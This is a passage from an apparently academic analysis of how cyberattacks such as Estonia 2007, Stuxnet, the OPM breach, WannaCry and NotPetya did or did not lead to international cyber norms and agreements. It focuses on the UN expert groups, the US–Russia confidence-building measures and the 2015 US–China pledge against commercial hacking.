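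These objections were serious, but a self-serving proposal can still be worth having. The weaker side in an arms race usually has the most to gain from limits. Richard Clarke, then a White House adviser, later admitted that he had personally rejected the Russian idea and suggested that the United States reconsider it. Maurer's (2011) history of the UN talks quotes the admission.

The first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a panel of officials from 15 countries, met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. RUSI's *UN Norms* attributes the failure to American opposition. A Russian participant, cited by Maurer, said the main dispute was whether existing international law was enough. In autumn 2005, the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution.

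Johnson wrote in his chapter that enthusiasm for a treaty was low, but that a few spectacular computer attacks might be enough to create serious interest in legal limits. The first such attack came in 2007.

### Estonia and Georgia

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and then three weeks of denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked computers send a website so many requests that real visitors cannot reach it. At the peak, 4 million packets of data hit Estonian networks every second, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Three days in Tallinn*. Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, lists the main targets as news outlets, online banks and government websites. At one point Estonia had to restrict its connections to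 the outside world so that people in the country could keep banking. The attackers did not target electricity, transport or military networks.

Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement and refused to help investigators. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Creates Cyber Defense Center in Estonia* reports that most of the attacks led back to servers in Russia, including some that the presidential administration used. This suggests that the Russian state was involved but doesn't prove it. In January 2008 an Estonian court fined a student in Tallinn for his part in the attacks, but no court has established who directed the campaign.

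During the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008, attackers flooded Georgian government and media websites with traffic and defaced some of them. Tiirmaa-Klaar, who was Estonia's ambassador for cyber diplomacy when she wrote, describes the attacks as a Russian operation to stop Georgia from communicating in the first days of the fighting. They were technically much like the campaign against Estonia. Georgia moved some of its sites to servers abroad. The ceasefire France brokered did not mention cyberattacks.

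Russia, which the victims blamed, had suffered nothing in the attacks, so neither was a shock to both sides. Russia was already calling for international rules, but because it denied any part in the attacks, it could not offer to change its own conduct.

The best-known result of the Estonian attacks is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn that Estonia had proposed years before the attacks. According to the centre's own history, *Our mission & vision*, Estonia put the idea to NATO in 2004, and one of the alliance's two top commanders approved the concept in 2006. The Jamestown Foundation dates the proposal to 2003 and adds that NATO leaders had already listed cyberattacks among the threats to the alliance at their Riga summit in November 2006. Estonia and six other NATO members founded the centre on 14 May 2008, with a planned staff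 of 30.

So the attacks did not produce the idea for the centre, which would probably have been founded without them. But Estonian officials recall that NATO had ignored their warnings until 2007, and the centre calls the attacks a wake-up call. The attacks likely brought in more sponsors and sped up the founding. This is another example of Kingdon's policy window, in which a problem creates an opening for an existing proposal. NATO also reviewed its defenses after the attacks, and in October 2007 its defense ministers called for a common cyber defense policy. The allies did not need Russia's consent for any of this.

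The centre also sponsored the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how existing international law applies to cyber warfare, begun in 2009 and published in 2013. It is not legally binding, and Healey and Maurer point out that all the lawyers who wrote it were Western. The lawyers agreed that the attacks on Estonia had fallen short of an "armed attack", the legal threshold at which a state may use force in self-defense, but disagreed about a more recent case in Iran.

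### A breach at the Pentagon and a worm in Iran

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious code spread through classified and unclassified networks of Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The code could send data to servers under foreign control. The Pentagon kept the breach secret for nearly two years.

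William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, gave the first official account of the intrusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and blamed an unnamed foreign intelligence agency. Press reports pointed to Russia. Lynn did not say what, if anything, the intruders had taken.

The Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives, and in June 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which began work in 2010. It merged two existing units, one that defended military networks and one that planned attacks on other people's. As with the Tallinn centre, the shock sped up a reorganisation of capabilities that partly existed already. But this reorganisation added to the country's means of attack, and Cyber Dialogue's *Wither "Rules of the Road" for Cyberspace* noted in 2012 that other states had followed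 with their own commands.

In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found a worm, later named Stuxnet, that used four zero-day flaws in Microsoft Windows to copy itself from machine to machine. It did little to most of the computers it reached because it was designed for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, the one at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Unlike earlier attacks, which had blocked websites or copied files, Stuxnet damaged machinery. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

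In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built the Stuxnet worm together. Neither government has acknowledged doing so. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts disagreed over whether damage of this kind amounted to an armed attack.

Microsoft repaired the flaws that Stuxnet had used, and Iran expanded its own cyber forces rather than seeking limits on such weapons. In August 2012 attackers erased the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal limited its uranium enrichment but not anyone's cyber operations. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Stuxnet raised the value of cyberweapons as well as the fear of them. It appeared to have set back an enemy's nuclear programme without an air strike, which gave the United States a reason to avoid limits on them.

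### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks revived during these attacks. A second GGE met in 2009 and agreed on a short report in July 2010, after discarding a longer draft at the last minute. Its members, who included American, Russian and Chinese experts, called threats to information security among the most serious challenges of the century. They recommended further talks on norms, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, help for poorer countries, and work on common definitions, but the report did not restrain any state.

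Tiirmaa-Klaar thinks the attacks increased support for Russia's resolutions at the UN. She notes the irony, since she also holds Russia responsible for the most famous of the attacks. Estonia joined the second group of experts, but Russia had proposed that group in 2006, before the attacks on Estonia.

The American voting record is harder to reconcile with the idea that shocks changed minds. Maurer reports that the United States voted against the Russian resolution every year from 2005 to 2008, including after the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Its position changed under Barack Obama, who wanted better relations with both Russia and the UN. In November 2009, a delegation led by a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council visited Washington for talks. The United States stopped opposing the resolution that autumn and co-sponsored it in 2010. By then Russia had dropped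 the request for definitions, which might have been a first step to a treaty, and had replaced "international principles" with the vaguer "international concepts".

The attacks may still have played a part. An Obama administration official explained the shift at the time by citing a growing understanding of the risk. But a change of leader and a weaker text explain the timing better, and Vaynman's work on upheaval inside rival states would predict something similar.

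The old dispute over content continued. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct that stressed each state's right to control its own information space. Western governments opposed it because they feared it would legitimise censorship.

A third GGE finished its report in June 2013. Its 15 members, again including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. They also agreed that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts, and should try to stop others from using their territory for unlawful attacks. These are norms in the sense used here, although they restate existing legal duties. Under them, Russia would at least have had to help Estonia's investigators.

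No single attack explains the 2013 agreement. Participants told Healey and Maurer that the Chinese delegation was willing to compromise because President Xi Jinping was about to hold his first summit with Obama. Healey and Maurer were too optimistic in thinking that the report had largely settled whether existing law applied. Tiirmaa-Klaar, writing five years later, describes international law as the central preoccupation of every group after 2013. The 11 norms that the next group agreed in 2015 were also voluntary.

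### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

On 17 June 2013 Obama and President Vladimir Putin announced the first cyber confidence-building measures between their countries. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out three of them.

1. The two national computer emergency response teams, which are the technical offices that help to contain attacks, would regularly exchange data about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country.
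2. Each government could send formal questions about a serious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These are offices in Washington and Moscow that have exchanged messages about missiles and arms agreements around the clock since the late 1980s.
3. A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, to manage a crisis directly. It would be part of the leaders' hotline system, which dates from 1963.

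The two presidents also set up a working group to discuss new threats. The measures addressed the danger that one side would see an attack coming from the other's territory, mistakenly assume that the other government was behind it, and hit back.

The agreement followed two years of talks, and The Moscow Times' *US, Russia Work to Expand Cooperation in Cyberspace* (2011) shows that officials were already planning both the technical exchanges and the crisis links in December 2011. It took the Cuban missile crisis to bring about the 1963 hotline, but it is hard to find a trigger for this agreement. The attacks of the previous years had made the risk of a misunderstanding easier to imagine, but the two governments had not come close to a cyber conflict. They seem to have agreed because the measures were cheap and could largely use equipment they already had.

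In the first week of June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed how widely the agency spied on foreign networks. One was an order from Obama telling officials to draw up a list of possible foreign targets for cyberattacks. The GGE report and the US–Russia measures were essentially complete by then, so neither is evidence that trust survived the disclosures. Snowden landed in Moscow on 23 June. Russia gave him asylum, and Obama cancelled a summit with Putin.

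The account of declining relations in *Cyber Space* (2023), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, starts with these events. Healey and Maurer also write that the disclosures seemed likely to prevent any further agreement on norms. The disclosures made American complaints about other countries' hacking sound less convincing. Still, the new working group met in Washington that November, five months after the first documents appeared. The two sides discussed how to carry out the measures and agreed to meet regularly, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

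Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 did more damage. The United States suspended the working group but left the crisis links in place. When American and Russian officials met in Geneva in April 2016 to review the measures, an American official said the meeting did not restart the group and confirmed that the hotline was still in force (CNN, *US, Russia meet on cybersecurity*, 2016).

### The channel in use, October 2016

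The first known use of the new arrangements came that autumn. Russian military intelligence had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers, and stolen emails had been appearing online since the summer. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least five direct warnings from the Obama administration to Moscow. Obama delivered one to Putin in person at a summit in China on 5 September. The last was sent over what the Senate committee calls the "cyber hotline", which neither side had used before.

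This was the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and it carries emails and attachments. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius dated the message to 31 October, eight days before the election, in an account that Wiener Zeitung also published as *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*. NBC Philadelphia quoted part of the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The United States was thus using one 2013 agreement to remind Russia of another, the GGE report, although that report had not expressly mentioned the law of armed conflict.

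The two governments exchanged eight messages, four each, of which the Senate committee found that only three had any substance. The Americans described the scanning of state election systems and then sent further technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said that it had been a victim of some of the same activity. (CSIS's *Cyber Dialogues with Russia* states that the hotline was never used. It may mean the voice line, since the committee's count leaves little doubt about the messages.)

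It is unclear whether the warning worked. Russia did not step up its interference before election day, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that American warnings had probably had some effect, though she could not be sure. Russia may instead have been responding to two earlier warnings that Obama had given Putin by other means, or it may never have planned to do more. The theft and most of the leaks had already happened by 31 October.

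The episode shows that such a channel can survive a collapse in relations. The channel also let Washington put its complaint on record in a form Moscow had agreed to. Rice said this answered a frequent Russian objection that the Americans were not using official channels, and another official told reporters that the choice of channel "was part of the messaging", as Lawfare recounts.

But the channel's designers were worried about mistakes, and in 2016 there was no mistake to clear up. The United States was confident that it knew who was responsible, and Russia had good reason to deny involvement. The 2013 measures let each side ask about an incident but gave it no way to check the answer. Such a channel is probably most useful when the government being asked is innocent and wants to prove it.

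## The US–China agreement on commercial hacking, 2013–2018

On 25 September 2015 President Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to help businesses at home. This promise ruled out a kind of hacking, while the 2013 measures between Washington and Moscow had only given each side a way to ask about an attack. Security companies counted Chinese break-ins before and after the promise, so its effect is easier to judge than that of most cyber agreements. It came less than three months after the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the files of 21.5 million people, so it looks like a case of a shock producing an agreement.

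### Naming the hackers

American complaints about Chinese commercial hacking predated that breach. On 18 February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published a report on a hacking group it called APT1, which it said had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and traced much of the activity to the part of Shanghai where the unit had its offices. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded. Because a private company had published the evidence, the US government could confront China without revealing its own intelligence.

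FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) argues that this report and others like it probably gave Washington the political support it needed. FireEye had bought Mandiant, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But the Pentagon did accuse the Chinese military directly that May, and Obama was preparing to raise the matter with Xi at a summit in California in June when the Snowden disclosures turned attention to American spying.

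On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The attorney general said these were the first charges ever against a state actor for such hacking, according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). The officers were in China and would almost certainly never stand trial. China responded by suspending a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up the year before.

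### The personnel breach and the threat of sanctions

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records, and at the time it also ran most background checks for security clearances. In April 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees (OPM 2015). Investigators then found a second, larger theft, which OPM disclosed on 9 July. According to its statement, reproduced by the homeland-security school CHDS, the theft affected 19.7 million people who had applied for a background check and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners. About 1.1 million of the records included fingerprints, a number OPM raised to 5.6 million two days before the September agreement. Applicants have to list their relatives, foreign contacts and debts, so a foreign intelligence service could search the files for people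 to recruit or blackmail.

The hackers had access from May 2014 to April 2015 and were active between June and January, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM's background investigation databases*. They were therefore active in the months just after the five officers were indicted. The Obama administration never formally blamed China, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015 and said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same if it had had the chance.

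On 1 April, before OPM discovered either breach, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the US assets of anyone responsible for serious hacking from abroad, including the theft of trade secrets. On 30 August the *Washington Post* reported that his officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals who had profited from stolen secrets. Such companies could have money and customers in the United States, so they had more to lose than an indicted army officer in Shanghai.

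Xi was due in Washington on 24 September for his first state visit. Earlier that month he sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, for four days of talks, according to Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?* The Fiscal Times carried a report that the United States would not impose sanctions before the visit, to avoid a diplomatic disaster. But on 16 September Obama told a group of chief executives that he was preparing "countervailing actions" to get China's attention, according to the White House's *Remarks to the Business Roundtable and a Question-and-Answer Session* (2015). His spokesman said afterwards that he hoped sanctions would be unnecessary and that the Chinese were being responsive, NDTV reported. Rollins and colleagues cite press reports that China had arrested a handful of hackers at American request before the visit.

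### What the two presidents promised

In the central commitment, as the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records it, each government promises not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals trade secrets, confidential business data or other intellectual property in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The commitment is political, with no inspectors and no penalty for a breach.

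The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had replied. A hotline would let officials escalate unresolved complaints, and a separate group of senior experts would discuss norms.

The promise does not mention spying on governments, which is what the OPM breach was, and the United States wanted it that way. Obama told the chief executives that all states, including his own, gather intelligence, and that he would try to stop China from getting American state secrets but understood that it would keep trying. He put stealing from companies in a different category. According to Rollins and colleagues, China had not previously accepted this distinction. It was easy for Washington to propose because, by Obama's account at the joint news conference, the US government did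 not hack for commercial gain, so only China had to change.

The wording has other gaps. A government that tolerates hackers without "knowingly" supporting them has kept its word. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted the point (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The promise also forbids theft only for certain purposes. In 2014 the United States had charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of designs for American military aircraft. Such designs could help the Chinese air force, which the promise allows, or a Chinese manufacturer, which it does not. FireEye found many cases in which stolen data could serve both purposes, and thought them hard to classify without seeing how the thief used the data. A company can detect a break-in on its own computers without sending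 inspectors to China, much as aircraft could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from outside Soviet borders, but it usually can't find out who reads the files afterwards.

The ministers first met in December 2015. Chinese state media then reported that Beijing had investigated the OPM breach and found that it was an ordinary crime, not a state-sponsored attack. The Americans had no way to check this through the new channel.

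Other governments soon obtained the same promise. Britain and China included it in a joint statement during Xi's visit to London in October 2015. In November, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, agreed in Turkey that no country should conduct or support such theft.

### The ban on attacking infrastructure

A few days before the summit, a more ambitious agreement seemed possible. On 19 September the *New York Times* reported that the two governments were urgently negotiating what could become the first arms control agreement for cyberspace. Reuters' *US and China in urgent talks on cyber security deal* (2015) relayed that the agreement might cover attacks on power stations, mobile-phone networks and hospitals. Williams's *US, China negotiating cyber warfare agreement* (2015) summarized it as a commitment by each country not to be the first to attack the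 other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. SC Magazine added that the talks were not expected to deal with the theft of American intellectual property.

The leaders instead made a promise about intellectual property and none about infrastructure. On infrastructure, they only welcomed the report that the UN Group of Governmental Experts had finished that summer, whose voluntary norms include one against damaging critical infrastructure. The *Times* had warned that a first agreement might go no further than a general endorsement of the UN text.

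Obama had hoped for more. He told the chief executives that states needed a framework comparable to the one for nuclear power, and that reaching it would take more than a year of hard negotiation. In the same answer, he said the United States was still the best at this, and that many countries would have serious problems if it went on the offensive. This may help to explain why no ban followed, since a ban would have constrained the stronger side. A ban would also have needed a definition of what it prohibited. Rollins and colleagues quote Chris Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, who said the next month that he did not know what a cyber weapon was, because the same code could serve for attack, research or defense. Litwak and King (2015), in *Arms Control in Cyberspace?*, thought arms control would be necessary but of limited use, given how fundamentally the nuclear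 and cyber domains differ.

### Whether the hacking fell

Nine months after the summit, FireEye published its study of Chinese hacking. It had reviewed 72 groups that it believed were working from China or in China's interests, and found that they had broken into victims' networks 262 times since early 2013, including 182 times in the United States. The number of break-ins began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the count for three months: more than 70 break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

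Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China seemed to be keeping its promise, citing the fall of 90 per cent over two years. FireEye concluded more cautiously that the agreement was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

The agreement may have mattered somewhat more than FireEye concluded. Between April 2014 and July 2015, FireEye's count of break-ins fell by about two a month. At that pace it would have been around 20 in May 2016, but it was under five. Part of this extra fall was probably not real, however. Mandiant estimated that victims in 2015 took a median of 146 days to discover a break-in, so a study published in June 2016 would have missed many that had begun that spring. The count also covered only FireEye's own customers and the victims who asked for its help. FireEye also noticed a dip just before Xi's visit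 and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

Some hacking of companies continued. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups active against corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Their victims included makers of semiconductors, an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. CrowdStrike, another security company, said in October 2015 that it had blocked intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies since the summit, the first a day after the promise. Neither company's evidence clearly shows that China broke the agreement. CrowdStrike had stopped the intruders. In the ten entries FireEye lists, the hackers stole passwords, set up hidden access and sometimes packed up files, but FireEye does not report seeing business files leave a network.

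### What else could explain the fall

The indictment of the five officers best fits the timing of the decline, which began within weeks of it. FireEye thought the charges might have made Beijing reconsider, although many Americans had dismissed them as a gesture. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it could explain the further fall in the summer of 2015.

Xi also had his own reasons to control the PLA's hackers. He was running an anti-corruption campaign and had cracked down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. In February 2014 he took personal charge of a new body for internet security. On 31 December 2015 he moved the military's cyber operations into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. That reorganisation can't have caused a decline that began 18 months earlier, but it may have kept hacking low afterwards while units moved to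 new commands.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused", and at least one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. Yet FireEye found no coordinated change in methods, and one group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States for two years without altering its tools. Better concealment probably explains some of the fall, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, because dozens of groups of very uneven skill would have had to improve at once.

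Some groups switched to targets outside the United States. One that had hacked several American victims turned to organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using servers in the United States as a base. NDTV reported that a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky saw a flurry of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015. This shift is compatible with the promise to the United States, but it suggests that China redirected its hackers rather than restraining them.

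The indictment and Xi's reforms probably started the decline, and the pressure of summer 2015 and the promise itself probably deepened it. The evidence is too thin to say more exactly how much each contributed.

### Renewed theft

By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", and that it had begun to erode the previous year. He also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" after the agreement, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that the hackers were sometimes working for the Chinese government. Joyce was speaking during a trade war, when American officials had reason to put China's conduct in the worst light, so his admission that the hacking had fallen is more convincing.

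Four security companies, including FireEye, had also reported new Chinese attacks on American firms over the previous year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. In November 2017 the Justice Department had charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-navigation equipment. The charges described a commercial purpose, which the 2015 promise forbids, but did not accuse the Chinese government. A Justice Department spokesman said the United States had asked China for help with the case and received no meaningful response, so the promise of mutual assistance had also failed.

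In December 2018 the United States charged two more men, this time alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their group had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the customers. Britain joined the accusation and said China had broken its 2015 promises to Britain and the G20. Those promises, copied from the US–China agreement, had not prevented the theft, but they gave Britain an agreed standard to cite.

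The move from soldiers to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors supports the view that Xi's reforms caused much of the decline in hacking. If the PLA's hackers had stopped because of a reorganisation, we would expect other agencies to take over once it had settled down, and roughly this seems to have happened. In that case the promise coincided with the pause but did not cause it. But the same pattern would appear if China had honoured the promise for about two years and then lost interest.

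### Shock or pressure

The best argument that the shock caused the agreement is that the OPM breach made Obama's threats believable. Sanctions against large Chinese companies would have hurt American firms too, and the administration had avoided them for years. After the theft of 21.5 million files, Obama could hardly welcome Xi to the White House without some progress on hacking. The first press reports that Obama was preparing sanctions appeared seven weeks after OPM disclosed the second theft.

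However, most of the pressure on China was in place before anyone knew about the breach. Mandiant had published its report, the Justice Department had charged the officers, and Obama had signed the sanctions order. The breach also shocked only the United States. If China was responsible, as American officials believed, its leaders had gained valuable intelligence and had no new reason to be afraid. The agreement also did not cover the kind of spying that had caused the alarm.

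The other explanation is coercion, meaning that one side agreed in order to escape a penalty that the other had threatened. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat of sanctions "seemed to have worked". The earlier worked example needs one more term to allow for this. Let C be the cost that a rival will impose on a state that refuses to sign. The state then signs if

p × L + C > R + M.

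China had little fear of American commercial hacking, so p × L was close to zero, and without inspectors M was close to zero as well. The condition therefore reduces to C > R, meaning that the threatened sanctions and the embarrassment of a failed state visit had to outweigh what China gained from stealing trade secrets. That gain may have been shrinking for Xi if officers were keeping some of it for themselves. The summit also gave China a deadline for deciding.

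The failure to agree on infrastructure supports this reading. The two governments discussed infrastructure and commercial theft in the same weeks, after the same breach and before the same summit. Attacks on power grids and hospitals could hurt either country, but the governments reached a specific promise only on commercial theft, where the fear was one-sided and the United States had threatened a penalty. The comparison isn't perfect, because a ban on attacking infrastructure would have restricted both militaries more. Still, if shared fear had been driving the talks, it should have had the most effect on infrastructure.

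Xi would probably have made much the same promise at the same summit without the OPM breach, but probably not without the threat of sanctions. The breach was therefore not a trigger in the sense used here, though it may have strengthened that threat. China later made Britain a similar promise without a comparable breach or any threat of sanctions, but by then it had already made the concession to Washington and gave up almost nothing by repeating it.

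This kind of agreement works only if China believes it will be punished for breaking the terms and spared if it complies. In July 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly to punish the theft of technology. Since the hacking had resumed before then, the tariffs can't have caused the relapse. But they were also a response to many other complaints, so China could no longer expect to avoid them merely by returning to the 2015 terms.

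## Power cuts and worldwide malware without a treaty, 2015–2018

In June 2015, the fourth UN GGE, with members from 20 states including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Obama and Xi welcomed them that September. Grigsby notes in *The 2015 GGE Report* that *Politico* called the group's report a breakthrough because it contained norms Washington had been promoting.

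The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) includes a norm that a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Under other norms in the report, states should not interfere with each other's computer emergency teams, and should help a state whose infrastructure is under attack, encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and try to stop malicious tools from spreading.

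The infrastructure norm has a large gap because it covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts had not agreed which cyber operations the law forbids. The same report says that norms do not forbid anything the law otherwise allows. The experts also did not define critical infrastructure, leaving each state to name the categories it considers critical.

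### Two power cuts in Ukraine

*Submission of Australia's independent expert* (Weaver, 2020) records that all UN members endorsed the norms in a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 23 December 2015, the same day that attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

The attackers had sent infected documents to employees of the power companies months earlier, stolen passwords for remote access and studied the control systems. That afternoon they took over operators' computers at three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers while the staff watched. They also swamped a call centre so that customers could not report the failure, and erased data on the companies' machines. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. According to LMU's teaching notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), the outages lasted between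 one and six hours and were the first publicly confirmed power cuts caused by a cyberattack.

Ukrainian officials soon blamed Russia's security services, according to a joint analysis by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings. The United States helped investigate but did not publicly accuse Russia at the time. It made a formal accusation only in October 2020, when it charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several later ones.

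A year after the first attack, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a second attack shut down a transmission substation outside Kyiv and cut power to part of the capital for about an hour. Fewer people noticed, but the method was more advanced. In 2015 people had opened the breakers by remote control, whereas this time the attackers used malware that could itself send commands to the substation's equipment. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analysed the malware the following August. Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that protect power lines from overload, so that engineers restoring the supply might wreck their own equipment, but this part of the attack failed.

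Neither power cut led to negotiations on limits. Both harmed only Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east and had no seat in the GGE. The norm did not protect Ukraine later either. Mandiant reported that the same Russian unit caused another power cut in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes.

### WannaCry

The two malware outbreaks of 2017 did much wider harm. Both exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the flaw and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. One month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members are not publicly known,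 published EternalBlue online.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody released WannaCry. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded $300 to unlock them, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* put the number of countries above 150. WannaCry stopped locking machines that evening because a security researcher registered a web address that the code checked before encrypting anything.

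The WannaCry outbreak disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England. The malware locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 had no recorded infection but still suffered disruption, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. The Department of Health later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated worldwide losses of up to $4 billion, but it did so within days of the outbreak, when the losses were still hard to assess.

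Most of this was preventable. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation was running either Windows without the patch or a version that Microsoft no longer supported, although NHS Digital had sent alerts in March and April. Inspectors had checked security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

WannaCry also hit Russia and China, and no earlier cyberattack had come closer to being a shared shock for the three powers. It infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry and disrupted call centres at MegaFon, a Russian mobile operator. In China it hit universities and left many PetroChina petrol stations able to take only cash.

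Three days later in Beijing, Vladimir Putin said that governments should discuss the problem at a serious political level, and that Washington had turned down a Russian offer of a cyber agreement the year before. But he also blamed American intelligence agencies for creating the tool. The United States concluded that North Korea, which was not in the UN expert group, had carried out the attack.

### NotPetya

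On 27 June 2017 attackers distributed malware called NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine use to file taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no way to restore victims' files. It spread using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA tool. It also collected passwords from each infected machine's memory and used them to log in to others, so infecting one unpatched computer could be enough to disable a company's network even if all the other computers were patched.

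Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, where the malware affected banks, ministries, airports and the radiation monitors at Chernobyl. But it could also spread to the rest of a multinational's network if the company had a Ukrainian office running the software. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx estimated its losses at about $400 million. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records and other important systems, some of them for about a week.

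The usual figure for the total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018. Nobody has published the calculation, so the figure is best treated as an order of magnitude.

NotPetya also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks. Rosneft said it kept producing oil by switching to a backup system. When Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, the Russian government denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian companies were among the victims. The damage at home made the denial a little more plausible, and there is no sign that it made the government more willing to accept limits.

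The 2015 infrastructure norm fits both outbreaks poorly, because it covers damage that a state intends, and neither WannaCry nor NotPetya seems to have been aimed at the hospitals it disrupted. The norms on reporting flaws and on the spread of tools fit better, but they also exposed the United States to criticism, since it had kept the flaw secret for years and then lost a tool that exploited it.

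### The talks that failed in between

A fifth GGE, now with 25 members, held its last scheduled session in the week ending 23 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry and four days before NotPetya. It failed to agree on a report. ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the failure to disagreement over three legal points in a single paragraph of the draft.

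- Self-defense. Western governments wanted the report to confirm that Article 51 of the UN Charter, the right to use force against an armed attack, covers a cyberattack serious enough to count as one.
- Countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as hacking back, but that the law allows a victim to take to make another state stop breaking the law.
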